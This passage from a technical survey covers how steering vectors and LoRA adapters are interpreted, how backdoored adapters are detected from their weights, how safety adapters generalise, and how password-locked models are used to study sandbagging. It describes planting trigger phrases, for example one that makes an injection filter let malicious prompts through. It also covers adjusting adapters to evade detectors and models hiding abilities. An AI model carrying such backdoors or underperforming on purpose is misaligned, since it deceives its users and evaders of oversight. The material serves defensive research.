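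The paper equates h with BAx, the adapter's own output, but the difference it measured in the residual stream also includes everything the base model computed from the output of adapters in earlier layers. The average length of this difference grew about eighteenfold between layer 5 and layer 38. An autoencoder trained on these differences describes the adapter and the base model's response to it together. Ward and colleagues avoided this by training their autoencoder directly on the adapter's scalars, though the scalars in later layers also depend on the output of earlier adapters.

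### A vector with no layers after it

Steering vectors remove half of the problem, because they do not read anything from the text. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at one layer, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and every weight of the model frozen. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, with answers sampled at random:

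| What they trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Best single vector | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Part of each gain comes from making the model's choices less random, as with the thirteen-parameter adapters. The untrained Qwen model already scores 24.8 if it always picks its most likely token.

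The last-layer vector is the easiest to explain. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u<sub>v</sub> for each token v in the vocabulary. The product is that token's score. If we ignore the normalisation, adding a vector s changes the score of each token by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score}(v) = u_v \cdot s$$

So we can find which tokens the vector favours by comparing it with every row of the matrix, a projection called the logit lens. The Qwen vector best matched the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, which is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

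Sinii and colleagues then measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first token of the answer. Because the model samples from probabilities, a vector present at every position can still have most of its effect at one position, where "To" is already a plausible choice.

If the vector mainly makes answers start with "To", as this reading suggests, then adding that word to the prompt should help the untrained model nearly as much. Adding it raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain, both with random sampling and when the model always chose its most likely token. A second training set produced a vector that also favoured "To". The prompt test is much better than a grade for a label because it shows that a two-letter word can reproduce most of the gain from thousands of trained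 numbers.

About a quarter of the gain remains unexplained. The experiment also doesn't show why answers that begin with "To" are more often correct. Presumably the word leads into something like "To solve this, we first…", and the base model was trained on careful solutions that start that way. Reading the vector can't confirm this, because the explanation depends on the base model.

Llama's last-layer vector is harder to interpret. It closed only about a fifth of the gap to full training, and its closest match in the vocabulary, "final", had a cosine similarity of only 0.12. The next closest was "Step", which the vector promoted mainly at the start of the answer. Adding "Step" to the prompt helped the untrained model. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding the word helped more than the vector, which raised the score only from 21.5 to 21.6. Sinii and colleagues suggest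 that the vector also disturbs later steps because it is still applied after the first word.

### One layer earlier

A vector added at the second-to-last layer still passes through all of the last layer. Sinii and colleagues inserted the Qwen vector at different points in that layer to find out which parts its effect depends on.

When they added the vector after the final layer, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector, so part of its effect depends on the final layer's computation. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that the MLP is the main contributor. To find the source of the rest, they added it to one component of one attention head at a time. Each head computes queries and keys, which determine how much each text position draws on the others, and values, which are the information it draws. Adding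 the vector to a single head's values restored the full gain, while adding it to any one head's queries or keys had little effect.

Attention need not matter here, because a shift shared by every value passes through an attention head unchanged. The head outputs a weighted average of values, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a position gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens. If every value shifts by the same vector w, the output shifts by 0.7w + 0.2w + 0.1w = w, and any other weights would give the same shift. This argument ignores the normalisation before attention, so Sinii and colleagues checked it by training a new vector directly between attention and the MLP. It scored 38.8, slightly better than the original.

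They describe what the MLP then does. The vector still promotes "To" at the start. Later in the answer it favours words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early, as well as line breaks and the symbols that open comments in Python code. They had tested how much of the gain "To" produces, but they did not do the same for each of these changes.

In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain when it skipped attention. No single head explained the rest, though several may work together. But a vector trained after attention did equally well, so the attention part may not be necessary.

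### The middle of the network

Vectors in the middle layers work best, but no one has explained them nearly as well as the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues tested in Qwen whether the shift caused by an early vector turns into the vector that training finds at a later layer. The shift from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the trained vector one layer later, but only 0.09 with the one at layer 26. At the output, vectors from all layers before the last produced similar shifts, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another. The last-layer vector produced a different shift, so its explanation does not carry over to the earlier vectors.

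The logit lens becomes unreliable here because it skips every layer between the vector and the output. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, applied it to vectors at all depths of a Llama model trained on school mathematics. The vector at layer 2 matched programming words and the names of people and places. The group suggested this was because code resembles formal mathematics and word problems contain names, but warned that later layers may change the signal and make such readings misleading.

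Other results on the logit lens are mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure based on it predicted which concepts a vector could steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that vectors can make a model perform a task even when the logit lens can't read them. Such vectors gave the correct past tense of verbs in 82% to 98% of cases. A clear reading is therefore useful evidence, but a vector without one may still be active.

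A steering vector's effect can be traced from the middle of a model to the output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, so their study is the closest one here to safety. They treated the later layers as a network of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output, and looked for the smallest set of connections that still carried the effect. In three models, 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it. Attention again mattered mostly through its values. When they froze how much each position drew on the others, steering became only 8.83% less effective.

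That narrows the search considerably, but 8% of the connections in the largest model, Qwen 3 8B, is still about 16,100. A list of that many connections shows where the effect travels but not what each connection contributes. At the last layer, by contrast, a single word accounts for three quarters of the gain. Across these experiments, the explanation was most complete for components with the least base-model computation after them.

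Developers can't put every vector at the last layer, where it is easiest to explain, because the last-layer vectors were the weakest in the table above. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found the same decline near the output in other models. A fixed vector near the output has few later layers that could adapt its effect to the text. They improved results at all four late layers they tried by letting the vector's strength depend on the current activations, much as in a rank-1 adapter. But this brings back the reading half of the problem, because an auditor then also has to explain when the vector becomes strong, which depends on the base model's earlier layers.

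Cai and colleagues also showed that a good explanation of one vector may not cover the alternatives. They trained a set of vectors, one for each chosen layer, then a second set at right angles to the first, and so on. On a science test, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%. But when Sinii and colleagues trained right-angled vectors at layers 14 and 15, each new one did worse than the last. The two groups used different models and training methods, so the results need not conflict. At least in some models, though, blocking one known direction would not stop training from finding another that works nearly as well.

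### The same vectors in a sibling model

If a vector has a fixed meaning, it should do the same thing in closely related models. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training sets of vectors, one vector per layer, on one model and inserting them into another of the same size and family. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative number means they did harm.

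| Trained on → inserted into | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Plain → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct → plain | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → plain | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Most transfers helped, so related models share some of these directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found similar sharing between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, using vectors for ten personality-like traits. Adding a trait's vector helped a model predict text with that trait. In one comparison, prediction error fell by 61.3% when the text and vector came from the same version and by 57.3% when they came from different versions. Vectors from an unrelated model family did not reliably help.

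But sharing is far from complete, and one transfer made the receiving model worse. The vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised that model's average score by 28.5 points, from 14.3 to 42.8. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same vectors lowered the score by one point, from 35.8 to 34.8. The −0.34 looks dramatic partly because this model gained only 3.1 points even from its own vectors. The loss is small, but it differs greatly from the gain in the first model. The vectors were the same in both models, so their effect must depend on the model that receives them.

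The prompt format can matter as much as the model. The 0.74 for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct comes from an experiment in which both Llama models used the same chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's question. In that experiment, vectors from the plain model raised the Instruct model's score from 3.3 to 17.0. When the Instruct model used a different template, the same vectors barely changed its score, from 11.8 to 11.7. An explanation of a steering vector therefore applies to a particular model and prompt format, and an auditor would have to retest it if either changed, even if the vector stayed the same.

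## Screening LoRA adapters for backdoors by their weights

An auditor who can't explain everything an adapter does may still want to know whether it contains a backdoor. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), and users often merge one into their model after only a quick check. Even basic facts about a shared adapter can be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) found public adapters that did not match the expected version of the base model and others that changed almost nothing.

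### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. The training set had 546 labelled prompts. To plant a backdoor, Lelle added 25 malicious prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, and labelled them "benign". The backdoored adapter labelled 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly, the same as a clean adapter. But when Lelle put the phrase in front of the 60 malicious test prompts, the backdoored adapter let all of them through, while the clean adapter let one through.

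A defender also has little chance of listing the inputs that set off a backdoor, because even the attacker may not know exactly which ones will work. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC numbers set off the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time. The same training method gave a Llama model a different trigger, with two of three backdoored adapters responding to almost any prefix that began with a lower-case "per", including "perfunctory".

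The weights seem a better place to look, because they contain the backdoor whether or not the input contains the trigger. With a LoRA adapter, the attacker doesn't change the base model, so the whole malicious change is in one small file. An auditor could examine that file without guessing the trigger or running the model.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They look at the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of one layer. For each matrix they take the update ΔW = BA and factor it as

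$$B = Q_B R_B,\qquad A^\top = Q_A R_A,\qquad \Delta W = Q_B\,\big(R_B R_A^\top\big)\,Q_A^\top$$

Q<sub>B</sub> and Q<sub>A</sub> each have columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, so they preserve lengths. All the stretching happens in the core matrix in brackets, which therefore has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter, the core is 16 by 16, with only 256 entries.

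The method computes four statistics from the singular values σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … of the core. Here they are for two made-up rank-4 updates whose singular values both add up to 10:

| Statistic | Singular values 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Singular values 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ<sub>1</sub> | 8 | 2.5 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squares) | 8.09 | 5 |
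| Share of the largest, σ<sub>1</sub> / Σσ | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Entropy of the shares, −Σπ ln π | 0.71 | 1.39 |

In the last row, π is each singular value's share of the total. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate and high when many contribute equally. The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The idea behind these choices is that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as "write HACKED whenever the token cf appears". Such a rule might need only one or two strong directions, while an ordinary task would use more.

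Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For each of three model families, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 clean adapters on eight ordinary datasets, plus 100 backdoored adapters with 1% to 5% of their training data poisoned. Half of the backdoored adapters used the rare token "cf" as the trigger, and half used the phrase "Important update:". The team used 80% of all the adapters to fit the regression and the rest to set the threshold.

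They then tested the detector on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per family. It classified all of them correctly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, a rate of 5.8% would produce 5,800 false alarms. The same limit applies to the rate of missed backdoors. Both limits assume that the adapters on the hub resemble those in the test, which is unlikely. The new backdoored adapters in the test had the same two triggers as those in the training set, and the new clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in the training set.

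All the main experiments used rank-16 adapters at layer 21. In a separate test that varied the layer and rank, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored how easily clean and backdoored adapters can be told apart, combining four measures into a number from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered much less, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. An attacker who put the backdoor in an early layer might therefore be harder to catch.

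No single statistic explains the result. The best one was the share of the largest singular value for Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The AUC is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some statistics were higher in backdoored adapters for one model but lower for another. Each family therefore needs its own detector, with its own labelled set of clean and backdoored adapters.

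The top output direction of an update can sometimes reveal the text a backdoor produces. In Llama, the team compared this direction for one update with every token in the vocabulary and looked for forms of "HACK" among the 20 closest matches. With 5% poisoning, the first such token ranked 4.75 on average. With 1% poisoning, the average was 20.35, where 21 means no such token appeared in the list. The detector also caught these weak backdoors, but an auditor could rarely have identified their output from the list.

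### The same idea with other attacks and larger models

An earlier detector had also scored close to 100%, and its developers tested it on attacks it had not seen in training. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The network takes as input the full query and value updates of every layer, which for Llama-2-7B are 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. It was between 98% and 100% accurate on four kinds of backdoor in adapters that classify news stories when the training and test sets contained the same kind of attack.

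The four attacks used a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style as the trigger. Sun and colleagues trained a network on one attack and tested it on each of the others, which makes 12 combinations. Accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as chance, in six combinations, between 54% and 64% in five, and 95% in one. The AUC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.99, so the network often ranked the adapters usefully but had the threshold in the wrong place. When Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks and averaged several networks, accuracy on the fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95%.

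The network trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC was 0, meaning it gave every backdoored adapter a lower score than every clean one.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who train their own copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights to fool it. They conclude that evasion is impractical because the adjustments damage the adapter too much. Their strongest adjustments do cause such damage, but a milder setting got 65% of backdoored adapters past the detector without lowering their accuracy on normal inputs. The backdoors still worked on 79% of triggered inputs on average. If both figures cover the same adapters, the ones that escaped must still have responded to the trigger at least 68% of the time on average. An attacker needs only one adapter that passes the detector and has a working backdoor, and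 can check both before publishing it.

Lelle's detector is much simpler than the other two. It computes the Frobenius norm of the update to each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, divides each norm by the square root of the matrix's number of entries, and takes the standard deviation of the 196 results. This takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, and it perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from four clean ones.

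The separation is unlikely to be luck, since four adapters picked at random from the 34 would have the four lowest values only about once in 46,000 tries. But four clean adapters are too few to set a threshold. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding the highest of the four and causing a false alarm.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the same statistic had an AUC of about 0.65. Poisoning raised it by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model, and the random seed of the training run affected it more than poisoning did. Thresholds did not carry over between adapter ranks on the smaller model either. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

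The two 2026 studies also disagree about which statistics work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were the weakest features, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Lelle got the best results from norms, while measures of how far a few singular values dominate were near chance. Lelle concludes that a backdoor does not show up as a dominant direction, but one task is too little evidence for such a general claim. All of Lelle's clean adapters learned the same task, so a small increase in norm was easy to see. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, and their norms probably differed for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

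Detection may also depend on where the backdoor sits in the adapter. Lelle took one backdoored adapter and replaced the outputs of certain matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's output matrices in four neighbouring layers cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. A detector that examines only attention updates would miss the MLP updates that mattered most in this adapter.

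Running the model worked better across model sizes than inspecting the adapter's weights. Lelle put about 20 different prefixes in front of malicious prompts and measured how far the most successful prefix stood out from the average. When some prefixes cited RFCs other than the one in the trigger, this test caught all 30 backdoored adapters without using the exact trigger. The same threshold also worked on every adapter Lelle tried it on from the larger Qwen model and Llama 3.2 1B. Without any RFC prefixes, the test caught 25 of the original 30, so a defender still has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

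### Checking an update against a brief

None of these detectors takes account of what an adapter is supposed to do. Bulut (2026) starts from that purpose in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* A team has a base model it trusts, a finetuned version from a supplier, which Bulut calls an update, and a brief of a few sentences describing what the update should change. The team must decide whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

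The main experiment used Gemma 3 270M. The brief was to improve the code for web requests without changing where the requests go. When the prompt contained a secret phrase such as "the Beech trial", backdoored updates made the model write code that sent requests to a server whose name ended in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script summarises the weight change on one page without running any text through the model. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, then reads the page, the brief and six sample tasks, and estimates the chance that the update does something security-relevant outside the brief. One of the page's two tables lists the tokens that best match the main directions in which the update changes each layer's output.

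The other table covers the last layer's MLP and is easier to interpret. The script takes each of the 115 different tokens t in the sample answers, feeds the token's input vector e<sub>t</sub> to this MLP before and after the update, and scores the difference against the vocabulary. Leaving out normalisation, the scores are

$$E\,\big[\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{new}}(e_t)-\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{old}}(e_t)\big]$$

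where E is the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. The table lists the five tokens that gain most. For one backdoored update, the row for "test" listed five forms of the word "invalid", and none of 22 clean updates had raised that word there. Anyone who knows that the server names end in "test" can work out what the update does.

Bulut compared this page with a low-compute test that does run the model. In that test, the old and new models both process the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. The same language model then reads that list.

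| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layer weights trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layer weights trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison of outputs needs only 12 runs, and it detects the backdoor even though none of the sample tasks contains the trigger. This makes it a useful exception to the rule that testing can't find a backdoor without its trigger. The updated model still writes "test" on these tasks, so a test of the finished code would pass. But the backdoor also makes "invalid" a more likely alternative at that point, and the comparison detects this change in the probabilities.

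Screening by weights also worked well when all layer weights were trained. The language model correctly described the redirect in all 40 updates it flagged. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the language model flagged none of the 47 updates. When Bulut instead removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. The language model may not be essential, though. A short script that looked for a new word in a server name or path scored 88.8% on Bulut's measure of balanced accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

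The method failed on LoRA adapters because both kinds that Bulut tried changed only attention matrices. The last layer's MLP was therefore unchanged by the update, so the difference in the formula was zero for all 115 tokens and the more informative table was empty. The remaining table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the language model flagged none of those 7. Bulut notes that this shows only that this page can't be used to read these two kinds of adapter, not that adapters are unreadable.

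The page also can't show a backdoor's trigger, because it covers what the update writes but not when. Other statistics may reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports one that ranked a trigger token first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small finetuned models.

### Recognising a backdoor and checking a change

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' spectral detector caught every backdoored adapter in its test, while Bulut's method caught none. The results are compatible because the detector had 100 labelled backdoors per model family to learn from, whereas Bulut's method had none and had to turn the update into words that a reader could compare with a brief. Neither study ran its method on the other's adapters. The spectral detector also has a blind spot. Its statistics come from four attention updates, which would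 all be zero in an adapter that changed only MLP matrices.

The spectral detector can't determine what an adapter does, because its first four statistics depend only on the singular values. Suppose an update is decomposed as UΣV<sup>⊤</sup>. Replacing the output directions U and the input directions V with other sets of perpendicular unit vectors, while keeping the singular values Σ, gives an update that responds to different inputs and produces different outputs. The first four statistics stay exactly the same. The kurtosis may change, but it only measures how extreme the entries are. A backdoor and a harmless rule could therefore have nearly the same 20 numbers.

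This matters because a narrow rule isn't always an attack. A shop might want its chatbot to answer with a fixed safety notice whenever a customer mentions a recalled product, and an adapter trained to do this would also link a trigger to a simple response. The clean adapters in the spectral study learned general tasks such as answering questions and writing code, so the study doesn't show whether the detector recognises backdoors or just narrow rules. Bulut included 16 updates with harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable when the secret phrase appears, and the language model flagged none of them.

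Bulut also gave the language model the same backdoored updates with different briefs. The model should flag the redirect under the original brief and under one that allows a redirect somewhere else, but not under one that allows this redirect. It was right under all three briefs for 39 of 47 updates. A detector that uses only the weights can't do this, because it must give the same answer for every brief.

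This is closer to the kind of verification done on the seL4 kernel, because the brief acts as a specification, though in ordinary language, but it is still far from a proof. The page covers the last MLP at 115 tokens and the rest of the network only through its main directions. In updates with other backdoors, the language model reviewing them flagged an added request in 6 of 15 cases and a one-character change to the server name in 0 of 12. A different language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer flagged 2 of the 16 updates that contained them. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it.

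The check that ran the model worked better on the adapters in Bulut's study. It tests the base model and adapter together, so it doesn't matter which matrices the adapter changes. But it covers only six tasks and would miss a backdoor that affects only tasks very different from those. An attacker could also try to hide the backdoor from this check by training the adapter to keep the base model's probabilities whenever the trigger is absent.

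Checking adapters separately can miss harmful combinations. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that look harmless alone can together make a model comply with harmful requests. Any inspection of weights also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain backdoored networks from clean ones, even with full access to their weights.

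## Safety LoRAs and the abilities the base model keeps

An adapter with no backdoor can still fail when a request draws on an ability its training didn't cover. This matters most for adapters whose only purpose is safety, because developers train them on a limited set of requests and then attach them to a model that can do far more than those requests involve.

### Refusals from a rank-1 adapter

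Training a model to reason step by step often weakens its earlier safety training. Developers usually repair the damage by training the model again to refuse harmful requests, but retraining all the weights reduces its reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tests whether a LoRA adapter can avoid this loss.

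The experiments used three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. The main adapters had rank 1 and changed only the MLP matrices. The baseline for comparison was retraining all the weights on the same data.

Each model received 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test, and a guard classifier judged the answers. The adapters made the models about as safe as full retraining did, while scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original model's. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in programming, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests. A second set of harmful requests gave the same pattern.

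An even smaller adapter changed one MLP matrix in each of 16 middle layers of the 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter model. It did as well as an adapter covering every layer in mathematics and science, and only slightly worse in programming. An auditor could follow it with 16 scalars per token, compared with 448 for Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not try to label the 16 scalars.

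Their explanation for the result is that refusing needs a change in very few directions, while full retraining changes many and disturbs the reasoning. They prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. Suppose the new task needs rank r<sub>0</sub> and the adapter has a larger rank r. Apart from a small extra term, the error that the adapter causes on the old task is at most

$$C\,\frac{r-r_0}{D}$$

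where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero on the old task, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. If refusing needs rank 1, the adapter has rank 4 and D is 60, the error is at most 5% of C. But the proof assumes that the two tasks use inputs at right angles to each other. Real requests are less tidy, because a question about nerve agents and a chemistry exam question draw on much of the same knowledge.

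The experiments have limits too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapters at their best training checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same tests, whereas a developer has to choose a checkpoint beforehand. On a small model without reasoning training, the adapter no longer balanced safety and usefulness well. They also left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, because they consider other defences better suited to these attacks.

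### A patch in front of the prompt

A safety component can be even smaller than these adapters. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 trained vectors, placed in front of every prompt as if they were extra tokens. For Llama-2-7B, this "safety policy patch" has about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's size. Training first teaches the patched model to imitate a safer model's answers, then to prefer those answers to its own unsafe ones.

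Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA adapters trained on the same data to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. The score in the table is the average toxicity of the most toxic answer to each prompt, which was about 0.78 before training.

| Component | Trained numbers | Toxicity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 0.21 | 24% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 22.5% |
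| Patch of 50 vectors | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 2.5% |

The patch matched the rank-1 adapter with about a twelfth of the parameters. It also runs faster, but this matters less because a LoRA adapter adds no delay once merged into the model.

Another experiment tested whether patches could make three overly compliant models refuse 320 harmful requests. The models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of the requests without a patch, and to none with one. By the formula for clean tests, 320 passes rule out failure rates above about 0.9% on similar requests. But the main results include no harmless requests, so a patch that made the models refuse everything would also have scored 0%. In all three cases, the patched model and the safer model it imitated also have the same fluency score to four decimal places, so either they wrote nearly identical refusals or some of the numbers are wrong.

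The patch is small, but it enters before the first layer, so it is probably harder to interpret than a rank-1 adapter in the middle layers.

### Requests outside the training set

With both kinds of component, someone who reads the entire training set still can't tell how the model will respond to other prompts. Training finds settings that make the model respond well to a finite list of prompts. Many different settings usually do this, and they can produce different responses to every prompt that isn't on the list. The base model and the details of training determine which settings training finds.

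As a toy example, suppose a rank-1 adapter reads an activation vector x with two components, one for how harmful a request is and one for how bluntly the user asks. The adapter causes a refusal when the scalar a · x is close to 1, where a is its reading direction. In the training set, every harmful request is blunt and gives x = (1, 1), while every harmless one gives (0, 0), so the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. If a user hides a harmful request in a story, x becomes (1, 0). The three scalars are then 1, 0 and 0.5, so only the adapter with the first direction reliably refuses.

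When the scalar is 0, the model behaves as if it had no adapter, which is an unsafe default if the base model answers harmful requests.

The developer could add stories to the training set, then requests in other languages, in code or in ciphers. But nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do, so the training set will always miss some abilities. An auditor could try to examine the direction a instead. That would be enough in the toy example, but in a real model the auditor would also have to know what the activations look like for requests that nobody thought of.

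The patches generalised well to similar prompts. Arif and colleagues trained one to reduce toxicity in Llama-2, and on a separate set of provocative questions it cut the share with at least one toxic answer from 84.2% to 5.8%. Gender bias was slightly higher with the patch than without it. Neither result provides much evidence about an ability that the model never used during the patch's training.

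### Hiding an ability behind a password

To study this properly, researchers need a model with an ability they can switch off during training and on again afterwards. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) developed such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, though their aim was to find out whether evaluators can uncover an ability that a model has but doesn't show.

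"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes training a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with about a billion. Including the password restores the ability immediately, with no change to the weights.

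The ability was surprisingly easy to unlock without the password. In tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Reinforcement learning often worked without any good examples, provided the locked model sometimes found a correct answer by itself.

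*The Elicitation Game* has since tested more methods for uncovering abilities in such models. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) wrote the most detailed successor, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. Sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on a test. They made models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer science questions incorrectly, in some cases using a LoRA adapter that allowed correct answers only after a password.

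Tan and colleagues found that one direction v in the residual stream often carried the lock. They computed it as the difference between the average activations in the honest and locked conditions, scaled to length 1. At a single layer, they then replaced the activation h with

$$h + (t - h\cdot v)\,v$$

where t is the average value of h · v in the honest condition. If v = (1, 0), t = 2 and h = (−3, 5), the result is (2, 5). Only the part of h along v changes. In 28 of 33 runs this restored the ability, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The edit has to come after the layers that write the lock's signal and before the model settles on an answer.

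The method failed at every layer in models with another kind of lock, which pushes the activations away from their original values across a band of layers. For these models, the team stored the attention keys and values that the password produces and inserted them into prompts without the password, which restored the full ability.

### A test for safety adapters

No published study appears to have used a password-locked model to test a safety adapter. The experiment could go like this:

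1. Lock the base model's ability to write working code behind a password. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that such a test model shows the intended behaviour reliably and keeps its general abilities.
2. Train a safety adapter on refusals, without the password.
3. Check the lock again. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on the weaker model's answers slightly raised accuracy in two of four tasks, so the refusal training might loosen it.
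4. Add the password and count how many harmful coding requests the model refuses. Harmless coding requests show whether the ability has returned and whether the adapter refuses too much.
5. Do the same with a copy of the model that never had a lock.

Suppose the adapter refuses 95% of harmful coding requests in the copy and 60% in the unlocked model. The 35-point difference would estimate how much safety depends on the ability being active during the adapter's training. A stricter test would also leave coding requests out of the refusal data.

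The password itself could distort the result. The lock trains the model to give its best answer whenever the prompt contains the password, and that training alone might weaken refusals. One could measure this effect by adding the password to harmful requests that have nothing to do with code. Tan and colleagues' edit is another check, because it restores the ability without adding text to the prompt.

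A failure in this experiment would be strong evidence of a gap, but a pass would be weaker evidence that there is none, because a locked ability is still in the model. If changing one coordinate restores nearly all of the ability, most of the computation behind it was probably intact during the adapter's training, and the adapter may have learned to respond to that computation. An ability that the base model acquires later could look quite different. Locks that disturb a whole band of layers would make the test harder and perhaps more realistic.

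### When the base model changes later

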